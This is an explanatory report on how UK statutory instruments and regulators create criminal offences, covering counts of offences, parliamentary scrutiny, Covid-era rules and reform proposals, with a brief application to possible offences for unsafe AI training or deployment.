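# Delegated legislation and regulator rulemaking for criminal offences by AI developers and deployers

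## What is delegated legislation, and how can it create a crime?

Delegated legislation is law that a minister or another body makes under a power in an Act of Parliament. In the United Kingdom it contains much of the detail of business regulation, such as the rules on animal feed labels and ferry lifeboats, and breaking it is often a crime. Chalmers and Leverick (2018), in *Criminal law in the shadows*, found that substantial numbers of UK offences come from delegated legislation, that many carry heavy maximum penalties, and that most took effect without a vote in Parliament. Delegated legislation is an obvious model for governments that want to punish dangerous conduct by AI companies but cannot yet define in an Act exactly what is dangerous.

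### The documents and who writes them

An Act of Parliament, also called primary legislation, is a text that both Houses have had the chance to debate and amend line by line. An Act that gives someone else some power to make law is called an enabling Act, or "parent Act". According to the UK Parliament's *Delegated legislation*, a chapter of the House of Lords' handbook on procedure, a minister most often holds this power, but other people and bodies can hold it too.

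Ministers normally use the power by making a statutory instrument (SI), a numbered and published document with a title such as "Regulations" or, less often now, "Order". The UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a manual for the officials who prepare bills, gives an example. The Marriage (Same Sex Couples) Act 2013 allowed civil partners to convert their partnership into a marriage, and left ministers to set out the procedure, including what information a couple must supply. An SI that stays within its enabling power binds people just as an Act does. The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, explains that Parliament can reject an SI but, with very few exceptions, cannot amend it.

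A regulator is a public body, such as the Environment Agency, that develops and enforces standards in one field. Some Acts let a regulator write binding rules itself. Even where only a minister can sign the instrument, the regulator may in effect write it. The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010), a consultation by the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, found that the push for a new offence in an SI normally comes from the agency that will enforce it.

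A code of practice is less binding. It sets out how people in a field should meet their legal duties, and they may depart from it where circumstances justify that. A minister, a regulator or an outside body can write one. Nobody commits an offence simply by ignoring a code, and under the government's guide, departments should not use codes to define obligations whose breach leads directly to liability.

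### The parts of an offence

Brenzol is an imaginary solvent that gives off flammable vapour when it gets warm. A law might make it an offence to knowingly store more than 500 kilograms of brenzol without a licence, unless the person was moving it to safety in an emergency. The maximum sentence might be two years in prison.

The conduct is storing more than 500 kilograms without a licence. The fault element, meaning the state of mind or carelessness that the prosecutor must prove, is knowledge. The emergency exception is a defence. The maximum penalty is two years, and the court chooses the sentence within that limit.

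Without the word "knowingly", the offence would be one of strict liability. The prosecutor would have to prove only that the drums were there without a licence and held too much. Legislators often soften strict liability with a defence of due diligence, under which a defendant is acquitted if it proves that it took proper care to avoid the offence. Richard Macrory, who reviewed regulatory penalties for the government in 2006, found that some offences imposed strict liability, some allowed a defence of reasonable precautions and some required knowledge or intent. He observed that the rationale for the differences "is not always clear". Where the wording doesn't mention fault, judges sometimes read in a fault requirement, and the Law Commission complained that it has never been clear when they will.

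Guilty knowledge is harder to prove against a company, because a company has no mind of its own. Under the traditional test that the Law Commission described, the prosecutor had to show that a director or someone equivalent personally had the knowledge. That is far easier with a family firm than with a large company that has layers of managers. Parliament has since loosened the test, but the problem helps explain why strict liability appeals to people who draft business offences.

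A fault element also gives defendants only limited protection when the law itself changes. "Knowingly" in the brenzol offence requires a manager to know how much is in the store, but not what the limit is, since ignorance of the law is generally no defence. If a minister lowers the limit below the amount in the store, a manager who knows that amount but missed the announcement is still guilty.

### Four ways to share the writing of a crime

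Someone other than Parliament can shape the brenzol offence in four ways.

1. A minister creates the whole offence. The Act provides only that the Secretary of State may make regulations about storing dangerous chemicals, and that the regulations may create offences with a maximum of two years in prison. The minister writes everything else, from "knowingly" to the emergency defence.
2. A minister or regulator writes the duty. The Act makes it a crime to break a "storage requirement" and fixes the defences and the penalty. The requirement itself (keep brenzol below 25°C, say) sits in an SI or a regulator's rule.
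3. A minister or regulator fills in a definition, list or threshold. The Act makes it a crime to store more than the permitted quantity of a listed chemical without a licence. Regulations put brenzol on the list and set the quantity at 500 kilograms.
4. A regulator issues a code that courts use as evidence. The Act makes it a crime to store dangerous chemicals without reasonable care, and the code recommends checking the seals on a brenzol tank every week.

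All four have real counterparts. The Safeguarding Vulnerable Groups Act 2006 created 18 offences, and section 14 gave the Secretary of State a power to create more. For definitions, the UK government cites section 10 of the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, which lets ministers update the meaning of "relevant animal" in the Act itself. A power like this, to change an Act by statutory instrument, is called a Henry VIII power.

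The list runs only roughly from the most delegated power to the least. Even the power to set a threshold can determine who is committing an offence. If the minister cuts the brenzol limit from 500 kilograms to 200, a firm with 300 kilograms in its yard becomes an offender on the day the change takes effect, though the wording of the offence has not changed. How much power the minister holds depends on the limits the Act places on what the minister may specify. An Act that lets the minister list "any substance" delegates most of the decision about what is criminal, while one that allows only substances that catch fire below a stated temperature leaves most of it with the legislature.

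Codes work differently, because the court still decides whether the firm took reasonable care. Suppose a code calls for weekly seal checks, a firm checks monthly, and its tank leaks. The prosecutor can cite the code, and the firm can reply that electronic sensors monitored the seals all day, which is better than a weekly check. The court may well agree and acquit. If it convicts, it does so because the firm failed to take reasonable care, not because it breached the code. The breach is one element in the decision and does not ordinarily shift the burden of proof, although the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is an exception. Many firms will probably follow the code exactly anyway, since that is cheaper than arguing in court.

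### A conviction and a civil fine

Breaking a regulator's rule is not always a crime. Many regulators can impose a civil fine instead. A civil fine differs from a prosecution in who decides the outcome, what must be proved and what the consequences are.

A conviction comes from a court, after a prosecutor has proved the offence beyond reasonable doubt. It carries a stigma and a criminal record, and for an individual it can mean prison. A civil fine usually comes from the regulator, and the business can then challenge it before a court or tribunal. The standard of proof for a civil fine depends on the Act but is often the lower "more likely than not", and nobody goes to prison for the breach itself.

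Prosecution is also slow. The Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive told Macrory that many cases took the best part of a year to get from discovery to prosecution, and a judge who rarely sees such cases may struggle to set a suitable penalty. Regulators respond by leaving many offences largely unused. Section 8 of the Asylum and Immigration Act 1996 made it a crime to employ illegal migrant workers, but it led to only about one prosecution a year between 1998 and 2004. The government later gave the UK Border Agency a power to impose fixed civil penalties for the same conduct. The Law Commission provisionally proposed a general rule of keeping the criminal law for "seriously reprehensible conduct" and using civil measures for the rest.

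The stop notice, a form of prohibition notice, combines the two systems. Under the Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008, a regulator can order a business to stop an activity until it has taken certain steps, and disobeying the order is an offence. If a regulator orders a firm to stop storing brenzol until it has mended a vent, the regulator has decided what that firm can be prosecuted for doing, though it has made no general law.

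### Rules that change with no new instrument

An SI can also take its content from a document written by someone else, such as a treaty or a technical standard. If the SI refers to the document as it stood on a given date, later editions don't change the law. Each new edition automatically becomes law if the SI instead refers to the document "as amended from time to time", which lawyers call an ambulatory reference.

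UK shipping regulations can change automatically when an international treaty changes. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, keeps revising the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, and the UK used to copy the revisions into its own law one at a time. According to the explanatory notes to the *Deregulation Act 2015*, that practice made the rules confusing and caused delays that led foreign ports to challenge British ships. Parliament responded with section 306A of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995, headed *Power to make ambulatory references to international instruments*, which lets ministers write regulations that refer to an international instrument "as modified from time to time". Once such regulations are in place, the government does not have to make or publish anything further when the treaty changes.

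Several changes took effect this way on 1 January 2026. Mather listed them for Parliament's information in a ministerial written statement of 16 December 2025, *Changes to international maritime law*. One requires newly built container ships and bulk carriers of 3,000 gross tonnage and above to carry an electronic inclinometer, which displays and records how far the ship rolls.

The UK government's draft *Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2027*, which would replace the current set, show the criminal consequences most clearly. The government's *Consultation document* on the draft (2026) invited responses until 30 September 2026. Under the draft, if a ship lacks navigational equipment that the treaty requires, including the inclinometer, its owner and master commit an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. A footnote covers new treaty rules, adopted by the IMO in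 June 2025, on the ladders and other arrangements pilots use to board ships. If enough countries accept these rules by 1 July 2027, they come into force on 1 January 2028 and take effect in UK law at the same time. Breaching them would be an offence punishable by a fine, and the content of that offence would change without any UK minister having to sign anything.

In the same draft, several duties, including some on operating steering gear, apply only to "seagoing" ships, meaning those that operate outside certain categories of water. A notice from a domestic agency, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, lists those waters, and the definition extends to later versions of the notice that the Secretary of State considers relevant. Changing the list would therefore change who can commit the offence.

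In the shipping case, one can reply to the charge that outsiders are writing British criminal law that Parliament expressly authorised the technique and the UK belongs to the organisation that amends the treaty. Sub-delegation (passing a delegated power on to someone else) has caused more unease elsewhere. Parliament's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, reviewing pandemic rules in 2021, described the presumption against it as long-standing and important, according to WiredGov's *Rule of law themes from the scrutiny of COVID-19 Regulations* (2021). In a Lords debate in January 2023, a peer presenting a committee's findings called sub-delegation potentially worse for democratic accountability than ordinary delegation to a minister (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The peer gave the examples of royal colleges and learned institutes, whose enforceable rules "Parliament may never see".

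### Why governments delegate

The most practical reason to delegate is a shortage of parliamentary time. According to the UK government, the Cabinet committee that plans legislation usually receives about twice as many bids for bills as it has slots, and at most a third of the time in the Commons chamber tends to be free for government legislation. Another reason is technical detail, since few MPs have a view on matters such as the right storage temperature for a solvent. Delegation also allows the law to change faster. The guide accepts it for emergencies and for fields where technology moves so fast that technical terms in an Act could soon be out of date.

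These are good reasons for letting a minister change a number, but weaker ones for letting a minister create a crime, and the government's guidance partly reflects this. Under the guidance, departments should take powers to create generally applicable offences only in exceptional cases. The guidance is less strict about regulatory offences, provided the Act contains safeguards, such as a cap on sentences and as tight a description as possible of the conduct that ministers may criminalise.

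Ministers may also have less public reasons for delegating. In its 2018 report *The Legislative Process*, the UK House of Lords Constitution Committee accepted that delegation is necessary, but concluded that governments were deciding whether to take a power based on what Parliament would tolerate. The Hansard Society says governments introduce bills that leave most of their substance to ministers because of administrative convenience, unfinished policy and a wish to keep options open. According to the official guide, a lack of time to develop the policy is a bad reason for taking a power. With a new technology, the good and bad reasons can be hard to tell apart, since a government may delegate both because the field moves too fast and because it has not worked out what it wants.

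An AI offence would raise the question of who decides what counts as unsafe training or deployment. Suppose an Act made it a crime to train or deploy a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) in an unsafe way. Someone would have to decide which models count, perhaps by setting a compute threshold (a number of arithmetic operations used in training, such as 10^25). Someone would also have to choose the tests that a developer must run, and the result that makes it criminal to carry on. Parliament could write all of that into the Act, or leave it to a minister or a regulator. It could also leave it to a statutory instrument that refers to a technical standard as amended from time to time, in which case engineers from the companies that the law is meant to restrain might help write the standard.

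## How many business offences are made this way, and who checks them?

Nobody knows how many criminal offences there are in the UK. JUSTICE, a law reform group, spent several years trying to count those in England and Wales, but in 1980 could give only a partial figure, the 7,208 listed in one handbook for magistrates. Gaps in legal records can also mislead prosecutors. *Frenzied Law Making* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a 2008 appeal, *R v Chambers*, in which it emerged at the last moment that the regulations behind the prosecution had been out of date for seven years. Neither the official database nor the commercial one that prosecutors used had recorded the change.

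### Four sample years

Counting the offences created in a single year is easier, though still laborious. In *Patterns of Criminalisation 1951, 1997, 2010 and 2014*, Ainsley, Chalmers and Leverick examined every Act and statutory instrument from the twelve months after the changes of government in 1951, 1997 and 2010, and from the calendar year 2014. They counted each distinct punishable act or omission as one offence, and leaned towards the lower number when in doubt.

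Under this counting method, a single instrument can add dozens of offences to the total. If the imaginary brenzol regulations required a licence, a maximum temperature and a weekly log, they would count as three offences, even if one sentence made all three breaches criminal.

| | 1951 | 1997 | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New offences | 863 | 1,395 | 1,760 | 2,106 |
| Made by statutory instrument | 704 (82%) | 1,377 (99%) | 1,513 (86%) | 1,935 (92%) |
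| Punishable with prison | 578 (67%) | 906 (65%) | 993 (56%) | 687 (33%) |
| Punishable with prison and made by statutory instrument | 532 | 896 | 867 | 638 |
| New offences that apply in England | 786 | 1,235 | 634 | 1,056 |
| Aimed at people in a special capacity | 81% | 98% | 89% | 91% |

The last row is the study's closest approximation to a count of business offences. It covers people who run a slaughterhouse, hold a licence, have charge of a llama carcass that may be infected with tuberculosis, or do something else that members of the public hardly ever do, so it includes some people who are not in business. But the row shows that ministers rarely use instruments to create crimes for the general public, and that this was already true in the 1950s. In 1951 wartime defence regulations were still producing offences, and breaking any provision could mean two years in prison.

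Two years is also the most common maximum sentence in the later samples. This is probably partly because ministers used the European Communities Act 1972 to implement EU law, and that Act did not let them create offences with sentences longer than two years. Other enabling Acts had no such limit. In 2014 ministers used instruments to create 55 offences with maximum sentences of seven or ten years, compared with three in the 2010 sample and 21 in the 1997 sample.

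The Water Environment (Controlled Activities) (Scotland) Regulations 2011 created 130 offences, each with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Chalmers and Leverick could not tell from the documents accompanying the Scottish Parliament's 2003 enabling Act why anyone had thought such heavy penalties suitable for secondary legislation.

### What the counts leave out

Three sets of regulations on the welfare of animals at slaughter account for 888 of the 2,106 offences counted for 2014. England, Wales and Northern Ireland each made one set to put the same EU regulation into effect, though the Welsh set never came into force. Without all three, the 2014 total falls to 1,218, below the figures for 1997 and 2010. Devolution inflates the later totals more generally, because governments in different parts of the UK often create the same offence separately. The England row in the table avoids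 most of that double counting and shows no steady rise.

The figures also cover only the creation of offences, not how many old offences disappeared in the same year or how often anyone prosecuted the new ones. Chalmers and Leverick don't claim that the numbers prove there is too much criminal law. The counts probably understate what ministers do in one respect, because they leave out changes to existing offences, such as a cut in the brenzol limit.

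The figures are also dated, because the Glasgow series ends in 2014. The House of Commons Justice Committee's *Covid-19 and the criminal law* (2021) still quoted the 2014 share to show how common the practice was. In 2014, 78% of new offences implemented an EU or other international obligation. Since Brexit, British ministers have mostly had no new directives to implement, so the present mix may be quite different.

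The Ministry of Justice promised in 2010 to publish its own annual statistics. The Glasgow researchers compared the ministry's early figures with their own for a similar period and found the official ones too low. The ministry also set up a "gateway" for new offences in England and Wales, which Chalmers describes as essentially an email address. Departments send in their proposals, and the Justice Secretary approves those that are "necessary". Ainsley and colleagues thought it too early to say whether the gateway had reduced the number of new offences. Leaving aside the slaughter rules, ministers and Parliament created 787 offences for England in 2014, far fewer than in 1997 and somewhat more than in 2010.

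### An instrument's path through Parliament

The enabling Act normally sets how closely Parliament will scrutinise an instrument, often years before anyone drafts it. Suppose the Act on dangerous chemicals prescribes the negative procedure. The minister signs the brenzol regulations, which makes them law, and then lays them before Parliament, which means the department formally delivers them to both Houses. By convention, the minister should do this at least 21 days before the regulations take effect. Either House can annul them within 40 days after they are laid, not counting recesses of more than four days.

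An MP who objects can put down a motion to annul, known as a prayer. In the Commons this is an early day motion, which has no guaranteed debating time, so in practice the government decides whether and when MPs debate the instrument. The Hansard Society points out that many negative instruments become law before the 40 days are up. A firm could therefore commit the brenzol offence while MPs could still annul the regulations. Most of the offences Chalmers and Leverick studied went through Parliament under the negative procedure.

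Under the affirmative procedure, the minister usually lays a draft and cannot sign it until Parliament approves it. A temporary committee of MPs debates most of these drafts, normally for no more than 90 minutes. The motion before the committee is only that it has considered the instrument, so members cannot use it to record disapproval of the offence. The whole House then votes, normally without another debate.

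There is also an urgent version, "made affirmative", in which the minister signs the instrument before Parliament approves it. The instrument can take effect at once, even before Parliament has received it. It then lapses unless Parliament approves it within a fixed period, usually 28 or 40 days, according to *Made affirmative*, an entry in the UK Parliament's online guide to procedure.

The bar on amendment matters little for a one-page order that changes a fee, but it matters more for an instrument like the Scottish water regulations. Scotland's procedures are similar, so a member who objected to one of the 130 offences in those regulations could only have opposed them all.

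### The committees

Committees do much of the detailed checking. The Lords' Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee first considers, while a proposed power is still in a bill, whether it is too wide and whether it comes with the right procedure. Once an instrument exists, as a 2018 UK Parliament report explains, the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments examines whether it is legally and technically sound, including whether the enabling Act permits it. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, which sits only in the Lords, considers whether the policy is wise, which the Joint Committee, with members from both Houses, does not do.

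The Joint Committee could object that the brenzol regulations failed to define "storage", and the Lords committee could ask why the minister chose 500 kilograms. No committee of the elected House of Commons has the regular task of questioning such choices.

A committee can report a fault but cannot correct it. The Joint Committee complained that the Animal Feed (England) Regulations 2010 imposed labelling requirements without identifying who had to comply, even though people could be punished for breaking them. The regulator, the Food Standards Agency, promised to amend the regulations at the next opportunity, but took three years to do so.

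Departments often also consult the affected industry, which may catch more mistakes in technical rules than Parliament does. The quality of these consultations varies a lot. When the Scottish Government consulted on an order about brucellosis, a cattle disease, in 2014, it received "very limited feedback" and inferred that people accepted the proposal. The inference may have been right, or the people affected may not have noticed the consultation.

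### How often Parliament refuses

Parliament almost never rejects delegated legislation. Lord Judge, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, said in a 2016 lecture that it had rejected 17 of about 170,000 instruments since 1950 (Mitchell, *The dangers of delegated legislation*). The law firm Kingsley Napley, in a more recent commentary on the Hansard Society's reform proposals, puts the number at 16. Either way, the rate is about one in 10,000. The Commons last rejected an instrument in 1979, when MPs voted down an order on the price of paraffin. The volume has stayed high since then, with ministers laying 1,946 instruments between late January 2020 and early March 2022.

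The rejection rate alone probably makes scrutiny look weaker than it is. A minister who expects trouble can withdraw an instrument or promise to amend it, and neither counts as a defeat. Governments with a majority seldom lose votes on their bills either, but the opposition can press for changes to individual clauses of a bill, and ministers often concede a detail to save the rest. MPs cannot use the vote on an instrument to seek such limited changes.

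The committees' warnings also probably do not make up for the missing votes. In the 2014–15 session, the Scottish Parliament's committee on delegated powers drew attention to problems in 64 instruments. Members proposed one motion to annul and then withdrew it.

### Offences made in a hurry

The Covid-19 pandemic tested these checks. It offers useful evidence for any field where a government might want a new offence within weeks, although lockdown rules applied to the whole population, while most regulatory offences apply to firms that can pay for legal advice.

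The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020) lists 582 coronavirus instruments up to 3 March 2022, or 30% of all instruments that ministers laid before Parliament in the period. Ministers signed 537 into law before laying them. Of the 417 under the negative procedure, 228 broke the 21-day convention. Across all procedures, 66 instruments came into force before Parliament had received them. The dashboard counts instruments rather than offences, and some instruments, such as those changing sick pay, had little to do with crime.

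Most of the new Covid offences came from regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament had widened that Act in 2008 with an epidemic like SARS in mind, and the Court of Appeal later said the wording of the main power "could not be broader". The Act limited the penalties, and almost all the offences carried only a fine. The regulations typically made it a crime to break a restriction, to disobey an official enforcing one, or to obstruct enforcement.

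Parliament voted on many of these rules too late for the vote to matter. In *Delegated legislation in the pandemic*, Lock, de Londras and Grez Hidalgo (2023) examined 81 sets of regulations that Parliament debated between March 2020 and March 2021, and counted 75 that were already in force at the time of the debate. Ministers had amended or replaced ten of them, or let them expire, before the debate, but Parliament still spent almost ten hours debating those ten. Another 29 debates took place when the rules had been in force for at least 25 days. About 330 other coronavirus instruments received even less scrutiny that year, because they went through under the negative procedure with no debate.

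A draft affirmative instrument normally takes six to eight weeks to get through Parliament. In their defence, ministers argued that waiting that long for the January 2021 lockdown would have cost lives, which is hard to dispute for a lockdown. They also said that Parliament had a chance to scrutinise the rules in advance at several key stages, including the November 2020 lockdown.

The argument from urgency weakens as the months pass. Lock and colleagues note that ministers tended to choose debate dates near the end of the permitted period. They also argue that an Act could have set out at least the principles of the regional "tier" system, because the government was finding time for bills that were neither urgent nor about the pandemic. Some ministers also used the emergency for other purposes. For example, the instrument that allowed trials of electric scooters had "Coronavirus" in its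 title.

Haste affected the drafting. One rule required people to isolate in a "suitable place" without giving objective criteria for what counted as suitable. Another banned off-licences from selling alcohol at certain times but let them stay open for deliveries and collections, so a customer could order from the pavement and collect the bottle. Daniel Greenberg, a senior lawyer for the House of Commons, gave both examples to the Commons Justice Committee and warned that apparently irrational offences reduce respect for the criminal law. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments reached much the same view, according to WiredGov.

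Ministers could also lose track of what the law required. When the Justice Committee asked Lord Bethell, then a health minister, whether social distancing was a legal duty or guidance, he replied that it was in the regulations and "totally unambiguous". The regulations he cited only required the organisers of certain gatherings to take account of government guidance, and did not mention social distancing directly.

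### What the reviews of charges found

Because the laws were so new, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) promised to review every prosecution under them. Its first review, of cases that finished by the end of April 2020, found that 12 of 187 charges under the Health Protection Regulations were wrong. Usually someone had applied the Welsh regulations in England, or the English ones in Wales. The CPS's *October's coronavirus review findings* reports that 10 of 91 charges were wrong. The Independent's *All 270 charges brought under Coronavirus Act wrongful, official review finds* reports that prosecutors identified 279 wrongful charges under the regulations, or 18%, in the first year, to March 2021.

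Speed and unfamiliarity seem to explain these errors better than the type of law does. All 270 charges under the Coronavirus Act 2020, which is primary legislation, were wrong, a far worse record than that of the delegated legislation. Parliament had written the Act's powers mainly to stop potentially infectious people from leaving places where officials could screen them, but police officers charged people in situations it did not cover. Both Houses had passed the Act after only four days and 13 hours of debate. In the October cases, the police rather than prosecutors had brought all but three of the charges, and most of the charges dated from the first weeks of the pandemic.

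Delegated legislation did worsen one problem, the frequency of rule changes. Ministers amended the international travel regulations more than 50 times before replacing them in May 2021, and then amended the replacement within three days. Police officers and company lawyers had to know which version was in force on a particular date.

The reviews also missed most people the police had penalised. Police normally issued a fixed penalty notice for a breach, and a case went to court only if the person failed to pay within 28 days and the force decided to prosecute. The CPS therefore never learned of people who paid mistaken fines.

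### Proposals for better scrutiny

Within government the main safeguard is guidance. The Cabinet Office's *Delegated Powers Toolkit* of 2025 adds to the existing advice in the *Guide to Making Legislation*. Guidance works only if ministers and officials follow it, and the pandemic gives some reason to doubt that they always do. Under the guidance at the time, departments were supposed to consult the Ministry of Justice before creating an offence. Sir Jonathan Jones, who headed the government's legal service when the pandemic began, suggested to the Justice Committee that the health department may not have had time to do so. A justice minister told the same committee that his department did not sign off on all criminal offences across government.

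The committee asked for a firm commitment to consult in all but the most exceptional cases, and to consult afterwards if there was no time beforehand. It also wanted the explanatory memorandum, the plain-language note that accompanies each instrument, to list any new offences and justify the penalties. This would take little effort, and MPs would at least know that an instrument on water abstraction contained 130 offences.

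Chalmers and Leverick would go further and require a vote in Parliament on every serious offence, though they consider a vote on all offences impractical. If "serious" meant punishable by prison, the rule would have covered 638 of the 1,935 offences that ministers made by instrument in 2014. Under the present affirmative procedure, however, each instrument would still get only a short debate and a vote on the whole text.

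The Hansard Society wants to replace the current procedures. Its plan begins with a concordat, an agreement between Parliament and the government about what belongs in an Act and what ministers may do by instrument. According to Kingsley Napley, the concordat would reserve the creation of criminal offences, among other matters, for Acts. If a bill departed from the agreement, Parliament could give extra scrutiny to the power it gave ministers and later to any regulations made under that power. A new Statutory Instruments Act would then replace the negative and affirmative procedures with a single process for every instrument, in which Parliament would decide how much scrutiny each one needed after seeing its contents.

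The Hansard Society's plan would suit a power that ministers might use for very different things, such as an AI power that let them both correct a cross-reference and redefine unsafe training. At present, both instruments would follow whatever procedure the Act set for that power. Under the plan, MPs could let the correction through and spend a day on the new definition.

Reserving offences for Acts would be a huge change, since Acts created only 171 of the 2,106 new offences in 2014, and time for bills is already short. The burden would be much lighter if an Act could create the offence and leave the technical detail to an instrument, but people would then argue about what counts as detail. The concordat would also rely more on political embarrassment than on legal force, and a government with a comfortable majority might put up with it.

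Somebody would also have to read each instrument and decide how much attention it deserved. In the Commons, any committee with that job would probably have a government majority. Businesses and departments would find it harder to predict when a rule would take effect. Ministers would still need a way to act first and seek approval later in an emergency, which is how most of the regulations in Lock and colleagues' sample became law during the pandemic.

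## Should anyone but Parliament decide what is a crime?

Some lawyers and parliamentarians object to ministers creating criminal offences at all. They think that creating a crime, like raising a tax, should require an Act of Parliament. Better committees and longer debates would make ministers' offences easier to check, but would not resolve this objection, because ministers would still be writing them.

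### The argument for an Act

The argument starts from the stigma and the risk of prison that set a conviction apart from a civil fine. A court that convicts someone declares, on everyone's behalf, that their conduct was bad enough to deserve condemnation. The legal scholar A. P. Simester, quoted by the Law Commission, wrote that a conviction labels the defendant "a reprehensible wrongdoer" and makes it appropriate for the community to think less of them.

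The argument continues that if the state condemns and imprisons people in the public's name, the public's elected representatives should decide what conduct deserves it, and do so in the open, where opponents can attack the text and try to change it. Statutory instruments don't meet this standard, because officials draft them in private and MPs usually can't vote on them or amend them.

The step about censure is probably the weakest, at least where the defendant is a company. The Law Commission conceded that a conviction in one country may hardly affect a multinational's reputation, and that a company can merge, rebrand or change its line of business, which an individual cannot. But neighbours will probably see the conviction of a butcher's shop with two staff as a conviction of the butcher, and most businesses are small. Chalmers and Leverick cite an official estimate that 96% of the UK's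 4.7 million private businesses had fewer than ten employees.

A defender of delegation could also say that many regulatory offences are too trivial to carry any stigma, so they hardly need Parliament's judgement. The Law Commission answered that such conduct should not be criminal at all. Under its proposed test, a harm would be serious enough for the criminal law only if a court could justifiably imprison someone for a first offence, or if an unlimited fine were necessary. Parliament would then have far fewer offences to debate. This is a good answer in theory, but it depends on governments moving trivial offences out of the criminal law. In 2014 ministers and Parliament were still creating more than 1,400 offences a year that carried no prison sentence.

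American scholars have made the same case against federal agencies, which write many of the rules that Congress makes it a crime to break. *When Agencies Make Criminal Law* (Fissell, 2020) argues that unelected officials lack the standing to condemn people in the community's name or to authorise their imprisonment. *Nondelegation and Criminal Law* (Hessick and Hessick, 2021) argues that the principles behind three existing legal rules support tighter limits on delegating criminal law than on delegating other law. Under those rules, American judges may not invent federal crimes, must strike down criminal statutes that are too vague, and are supposed to resolve serious doubts about a statute's meaning in the defendant's favour.

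They also thought that the usual reasons for delegating are weaker for crimes. An agency may well know better than Congress how much of a pollutant kills fish, but that doesn't settle whether a factory manager who discharges the pollutant deserves prison.

### The Law Commission's proposal

In 2010 the Law Commission provisionally proposed that only an Act of Parliament should create a criminal offence or amend one in more than "minor details". It described creating an offence as a step close to constitutional significance. It counted more than 60 national regulators with some power to make criminal law, subject to various checks.

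The Law Commission's main complaint was that governments promised to create offences sparingly but took powers that didn't require them to. In 1999 a minister told the House of Lords that governments should create offences "only when absolutely necessary". Yet section 12 of the Animal Welfare Act 2006 lets ministers make whatever regulations they think fit for promoting animal welfare, and make breaches punishable by prison. The Commission pointed out that ministers could use this power to make it an imprisonable offence to stroke a pet's fur the wrong way or play loud music near it.

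The RSPCA, an animal charity that brings many prosecutions under the Act, thought this was overstated. In the replies that the Law Commission later published, the charity noted that every regulation so far had gone through public consultation and parliamentary approval. That describes how the power had been used, whereas the Law Commission was worried about how wide it was. A few years of sensible use are some reassurance, but the next minister could still use the power differently.

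The Law Commission considered replacing "thinks fit" with "necessary" but rejected the change. It argued that, in practice, nobody could separate the offences a regulator thought fit from those it thought necessary. Asking whether an offence was objectively necessary would not help either, it argued, because governments set up expert regulators to judge what a field needs. It concluded that regulators should continue to prosecute but lose the power to create crimes.

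In a footnote, the Law Commission declined to say what the exception for "minor details" would mean in practice. The law firm Clifford Chance and the Confederation of British Industry (CBI) wanted no exception, partly because they couldn't see how anyone would define it. The accountants' professional body, the ICAEW, suggested letting ministers use instruments to reduce unnecessary burdens or correct unintended consequences, but not to make an offence more onerous. That rule is clearer than "minor details". But while it would let a minister raise the brenzol limit from 500 kilograms to 800, it would not let a minister cut the limit to 200, even if chemists discovered that brenzol was more explosive than anyone had thought.

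The Bar Council and the Criminal Bar Association, which represent barristers, asked whether a new regulation creates a new offence when an Act already makes it a crime to breach such regulations. Section 33(1)(c) of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, makes it an offence to contravene any health and safety regulation, and ministers often change those regulations. If each new regulation creates an offence, each would need an Act under the proposal, and the barristers feared that this could paralyse whole regulatory systems. If Parliament already created the offence in 1974, the proposal would be easy to get round, because any department could ask Parliament for a similar one-line offence and then write the rules itself.

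### The Lords committee's objection

In 2016 the House of Lords Constitution Committee examined clause 34 of the Children and Social Work Bill, which provided for criminal offences linked to other parts of the bill. Those parts contained little detail and depended on future regulations, so peers were being asked to approve crimes without knowing what conduct they would cover. The committee said that Parliament should fully scrutinise new offences "whether or not punishable by imprisonment". In its 2018 report it called the creation of offences through delegated powers "constitutionally unacceptable", a political judgement that doesn't make the practice unlawful.

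Unlike the Law Commission, the committee did not pair its objection with a plan to shrink the criminal law. It accepted delegated legislation for minor and technical matters. It also accepted the government's list of broader uses, provided ministers applied them rigorously. The list included small policy changes in a novel field, where ministers may want to adjust the rules based on experience, and details that need frequent updating.

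The hard part is telling an offence from its details. The Bar Council told the committee that the line between policy and implementation is difficult to draw in any general way. Ruth Fox, the director of the Hansard Society, said her organisation had struggled to find principles that people in government and Parliament could agree on. A change to the brenzol limit could fall on either side of the line. Lowering it from 500 kilograms to 490 looks like a technical adjustment, while cutting it to one kilogram would make every hardware shop that sells brenzol a potential defendant.

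### The case for delegation

The Ministry of Justice opposed the Law Commission's proposal. It argued that Parliament had passed the enabling Acts, had decided in each case that secondary legislation provided enough scrutiny, and could repeal any power it regretted. On this view, a rule that only Acts may create crimes would restrict Parliament more than protect it.

This is a serious point, but it assumes that Parliament can take back a power about as easily as it grants one. Repeal normally needs parliamentary time, which the government controls, and ministers seldom give up their powers voluntarily. Enabling Acts also outlast the MPs who voted for them, as the use of a 1984 Act during the pandemic showed. Parliament has more influence when it grants a power. The Lords committee that examines proposed powers estimated that governments accepted about 66% of its recommendations, according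 to evidence in the UK Parliament report.

Regulators put more weight on time and technical detail. The Health and Safety Executive told the Law Commission that Parliament would not have time to deal with all health and safety law in Acts. Exposure limits for chemicals change with the science, and one set of regulations relies on an approved list of dangerous micro-organisms so that officials can add something like swine flu quickly. A Commons debate would probably add little to the classification of a virus. Trading standards officers in north-west England recalled that new regulations came out daily or weekly during the BSE and foot-and-mouth outbreaks.

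An Act doesn't guarantee a proper debate. The Residential Landlords Association "heartily" endorsed the Law Commission's proposal, but warned that it would be effectively worthless if governments kept using timetables to cut short debates on bills. The hurried passage of the Coronavirus Act 2020 suggests that this concern was justified.

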